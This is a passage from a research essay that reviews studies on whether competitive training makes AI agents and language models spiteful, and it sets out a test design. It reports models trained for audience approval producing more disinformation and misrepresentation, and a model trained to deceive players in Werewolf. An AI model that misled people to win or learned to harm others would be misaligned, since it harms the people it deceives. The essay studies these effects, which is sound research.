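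In two larger games for five players, any agent can pay 1 point to fine another agent 50, so even slight envy can make fining worthwhile. For an agent far behind all four others, a fine narrows one gap by 49 and widens the other three by 1 each, which is worth the point if the agent's envy weight, α, is above 4/46, or about 0.09. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if players pick too many, a single envious agent fined the others enough to preserve the supply, although the fines wiped out much of what the group earned.

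### Letting selection shape the reward

Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution alone could produce such preferences. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested this in the same five-player games in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They replaced the formula with a small network that turned every player's recent rewards into an extra reward for the agent, and evolved the network in a population of 50 agents.

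The evolved rewards did little to increase cooperation when agents were matched at random and selected for their individual scores. In Cleanup, where someone has to clear waste before apples will grow, groups did no better than agents without a social reward, which ended up with nothing. In Harvest, they did only moderately better. Cooperation emerged when cooperative agents played mainly with one another, or when all five players shared a reward network selected for the group's total score.

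Selection on individual scores therefore produced no altruism, but it is unclear whether it produced spite. In Harvest, these agents fined each other more than agents with the shared network did. But fining may have raised their own scores by driving rivals away from the apples. Wang and colleagues report the evolved weights only for the shared networks, so we can't tell whether the individually selected agents found other players' losses rewarding.

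Selection was also unlikely to favour spite in a population that large. By Schaffer's measure of relative payoff, an agent that imposes a fine lowers its own payoff by 1 and the average payoff of the other 49 by 50/49, for a relative gain of 0.02. If the five players in one game had competed only with each other for survival, the relative gain would have been 50/4 − 1, or 11.5. An experiment that selected agents within fixed groups of five would be a much better test.

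### What own-reward training does to language models

A language model starts with norms learned from text and post-training, and reinforcement learning can weaken these norms even when the reward doesn't depend on the other player's payoff. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models in three two-player social dilemmas, rewarding each player for its own payoff, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, they left out the name of the game and called the actions A and B. In all three games, the players' average rewards settled at the level that greedy players earn.

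In one of the games, players say how many items they want, and if they ask for more than there are in total, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. If the second player asks for none, the first can take all ten and get 100 points. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, so the second player gains 5 points and the first loses 50. Both a spiteful player and a selfish one would ask for all ten hats, so an agent that does this after competitive training is showing spite only if it does more harm than a copy trained on its own payoff.

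Cooperation rates may also be uninformative for newer models. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. If a model already always defects, competitive training can't raise its defection rate, so the test needs an option that harms others and also lowers the model's own payoff.

Piche and colleagues also tried a training rule that builds in reciprocity. The rule reinforces actions that help the opponent when the agent's recent actions have turned out better than expected, and actions that hurt the opponent when its recent actions have turned out worse. The resulting agents cooperated but punished greedy players, which protected them from exploitation. This is useful in a repeated game, but this kind of training could lead to vengefulness if the habit carried over to situations where it isn't useful. One could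 test for this by letting such an agent give up some of its own reward to punish a player it will never meet again.

### Rewarding the lead itself

The closest study to the full test is Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, in which two players negotiate over books, hats and balls that they value differently. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Each model's reward was

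X + λY

where X is its own points and Y is the other player's. This is the spiteful utility with w = −λ. Liao, Tomlin and Klein trained separate models with λ at 0, 1 and −1, so one model learned from its own points, one from the total and one from its lead. In each of up to ten rounds, a model played 500 games against itself and then trained on the dialogues that scored above average.

The table shows the value each reward assigns to a deal that gives the model 6 points and the other player 8, and how average scores changed with training.

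| Reward | Value of the deal | Score against itself | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 6 | 0.4 to 5.8 | 0.8 to 4.9 |
| Total points | 14 | 0.7 to 12.1 | 4.6 to 11.6 |
| Lead | −2 | Always averages 0 | Not measured |

The model rewarded for its lead over the other player learned to reach agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary trials it often failed to agree with people. These failures have simpler explanations than hostility. Failing to agree scores 0, so a player who cares about the lead should refuse any deal that leaves it behind, much as a competitive responder refuses a low ultimatum offer. The model may also have been bad at negotiating. GPT-3.5 initially reached a deal with itself in only 6.8 per cent of games, and Liao and colleagues concluded that the trained model had overfitted to playing itself. Few games had a positive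 score, so they also trained it on games that ended in an agreement worth 0, which means the reward was not purely competitive.

Liao and colleagues tested their models against new opponents, but only in the game used for training. We therefore don't know whether the model trained on its lead over its opponent would reject an unequal offer in an ultimatum game, or pay to destroy a stranger's money.

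### Self-play for better reasoning

Newer work uses competition mainly to teach reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a trading game, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. A copy trained instead on 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7 per cent.

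Zero-sum rewards don't favour spite over a wish to win, but the trading game might still teach a model the harmful habit of refusing trades that help its opponent more than itself. Only one player can win, even though a trade can benefit both because they value the resources differently.

Some habits carried over from the games to other tasks. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the models' written reasoning late in training. They found case-by-case reasoning in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. A habit of hurting opponents might also carry over, but these figures give little indication of how far.

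The new games in the main comparison were also contests. In one of them, Truth and Deception, the trained model won 84.0 per cent of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 49.6 per cent before training. An ordinary instruction-trained model won 75.5 per cent, so a model can gain most of that skill without competitive training. None of these tests had the model choose between helping and harming someone when nothing depended on winning.

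Developers could soon use far more games of this kind. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new families of zero-sum games and expanded them, together with the three from *SPIRAL*, into 336 variants. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.5 on 13 reasoning benchmarks before training, 62.5 after learning from a larger model's games, and 64.9 after then playing against itself, so most of the improvement came from imitating a competitive player. A copy trained on the same amount of reasoning data from the same larger model, but without games, scored 60.8. The two copies are well suited to a test of social preferences because they had the same teacher but only one learned from competition.

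*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) extends self-play beyond games. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and in one version their rewards are zero-sum. That version was evaluated on AlpacaEval, which again measures ability (how well models follow instructions) and not attitudes to others.

### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025) studied a more commercial kind of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. A model wrote two messages about the same product, political candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

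GPT-4o checked for harmful content in the messages each model wrote before and after training. The table shows the percentage of messages with harmful content for the variant that learned from the audience's thoughts.

| Content | Qwen3 8B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
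| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter.

This is evidence that training for popularity can make models less honest, but it is not much evidence about spite. The two messages came from the same model, and neither could make the other less persuasive. A message won by appealing to the audience, so the training never rewarded the model for harming a competitor. The people harmed were the customers and voters the model misled, and misleading them helped it win.

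Competition may not have caused all of the increase. With the simpler training method, Qwen's win rate in sales rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, or from about 9 to about 15 of 1,024 sales pitches. Fine-tuning on any of the model's own messages might have had a similar effect. Fine-tuning a copy on randomly chosen messages would help to test this.

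### Training to find and mislead opponents

In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon, players have secret roles and try to work out who is on the other side. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first gave a model a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. This did not reliably improve its play. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38.

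Rewards for particular skills worked better. In a task based on Werewolf, each model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wants the group to vote for somebody else. The model chose an innocent player and earned rewards when the others voted for that player. All five models improved, with reported gains of 2.1 to 28.7 per cent in the share of votes their target received.

The researchers also trained a model to play every member of the villagers' side, rewarding it for identifying roles and influencing votes. In a nine-player game, it won between 72 and 96 per cent of matches against nine opposing models, including some it had not trained against. Its skill therefore carries over to new opponents, but because the matches used the same rules as the training, they don't show whether any attitude would carry over to new situations.

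Of the studies described here, the Minion task comes closest to training a model to pick a victim, but hurting that player helps the model's side win. A model that generalised from team games might also become hostile only to opponents and stay helpful to teammates. Researchers could test for this by letting the model pay to reduce another player's earnings in an unrelated task, and varying whether the prompt describes that player as a former opponent, a former teammate or a stranger.

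### A design for the full test

The full experiment could use Liao and colleagues' reward with a newer model and a different training game. The game would have to let players change the total number of points. If they only divide a fixed sum P, a player with X points leads by X − (P − X) = 2X − P. This lead rises with the player's own points, so training on either one favours the same behaviour. The game could simply let each player give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's, which would raise the reward by 2 for a model trained on its lead and lower it by 1 for a model trained on its own points. Each match should last one round, so that destroying points can't deter anyone. The prompt should be identical for every group and state no goal, because otherwise the models might only learn to follow different instructions.

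After training, each model would make single choices in games it has not seen. The table shows what it would do if its training reward, X + λY, had become its preference. The first two choices come from the money-burning test proposed earlier, and all three start with 12 points for the model and 8 for the other player.

| Choice | Trained on own points | Trained on lead | Trained on total |
|---|---|---|---|
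| Pay 1 to destroy 4 of the other's points | No | Yes | No |
| Pay 1 to destroy 1 of the other's points | No | Indifferent | No |
| Give the other player 4 extra points at no cost | Indifferent | No | Yes |
| Accept 2 out of 10 in an ultimatum game | Yes | No | Yes |

Even a model trained to maximize its lead over the other player would not match the middle column if it had learned to compete only where competition is rewarded. If it regularly gave up 1 point to destroy 1 of the other player's, it would have become more spiteful than its training rewarded. The Give choice, copied from the button in Hughes and colleagues' game, would detect a preference for relative standing too weak to make the model give up points to harm the other player.

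Researchers would need several controls to interpret these choices:

- The original model, to show how it chose before any of this training.
- A copy fine-tuned on randomly chosen matches, to measure the effect of fine-tuning on game transcripts.
- The usual checks on prompted choices: questions about the payoffs, an option to pay for nothing, several wordings, and versions with and without a statement that only the model's own points count.

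Researchers should also repeat the training several times with each reward. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model four times to identify werewolves, its performance improved by 14.8 to 35.7 percentage points, depending on the run. Even with a thousand answers from a single trained model, researchers could not tell whether the reward or an unusual training run had caused a difference.

If the models trained to maximize their lead did more harm, researchers could test how far this extends, first with a reworded training game, then with the choices in the table, and then with ordinary work, such as grading another model's report when a low grade brings the grader no benefit. If the harm disappeared as soon as the task stopped looking like a game, that would suggest the models had learned a rule for games. It would be more worrying if they also graded reports more harshly.

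An easier first step would be to give these choices to models that researchers have already trained. *SPIRAL* and *Moloch's Bargain* both include versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their study of altruism, Zhang and colleagues found a steering vector in this model that changes how generous it is as the dictator in a dictator game and how much it contributes to public goods. Researchers could compare the models' choices before and after competitive training, and check whether the training had shifted their internal activity in the selfish direction. They would first need to confirm that the vector still affected giving in the trained models, because fine-tuning can change what a direction in the network represents.
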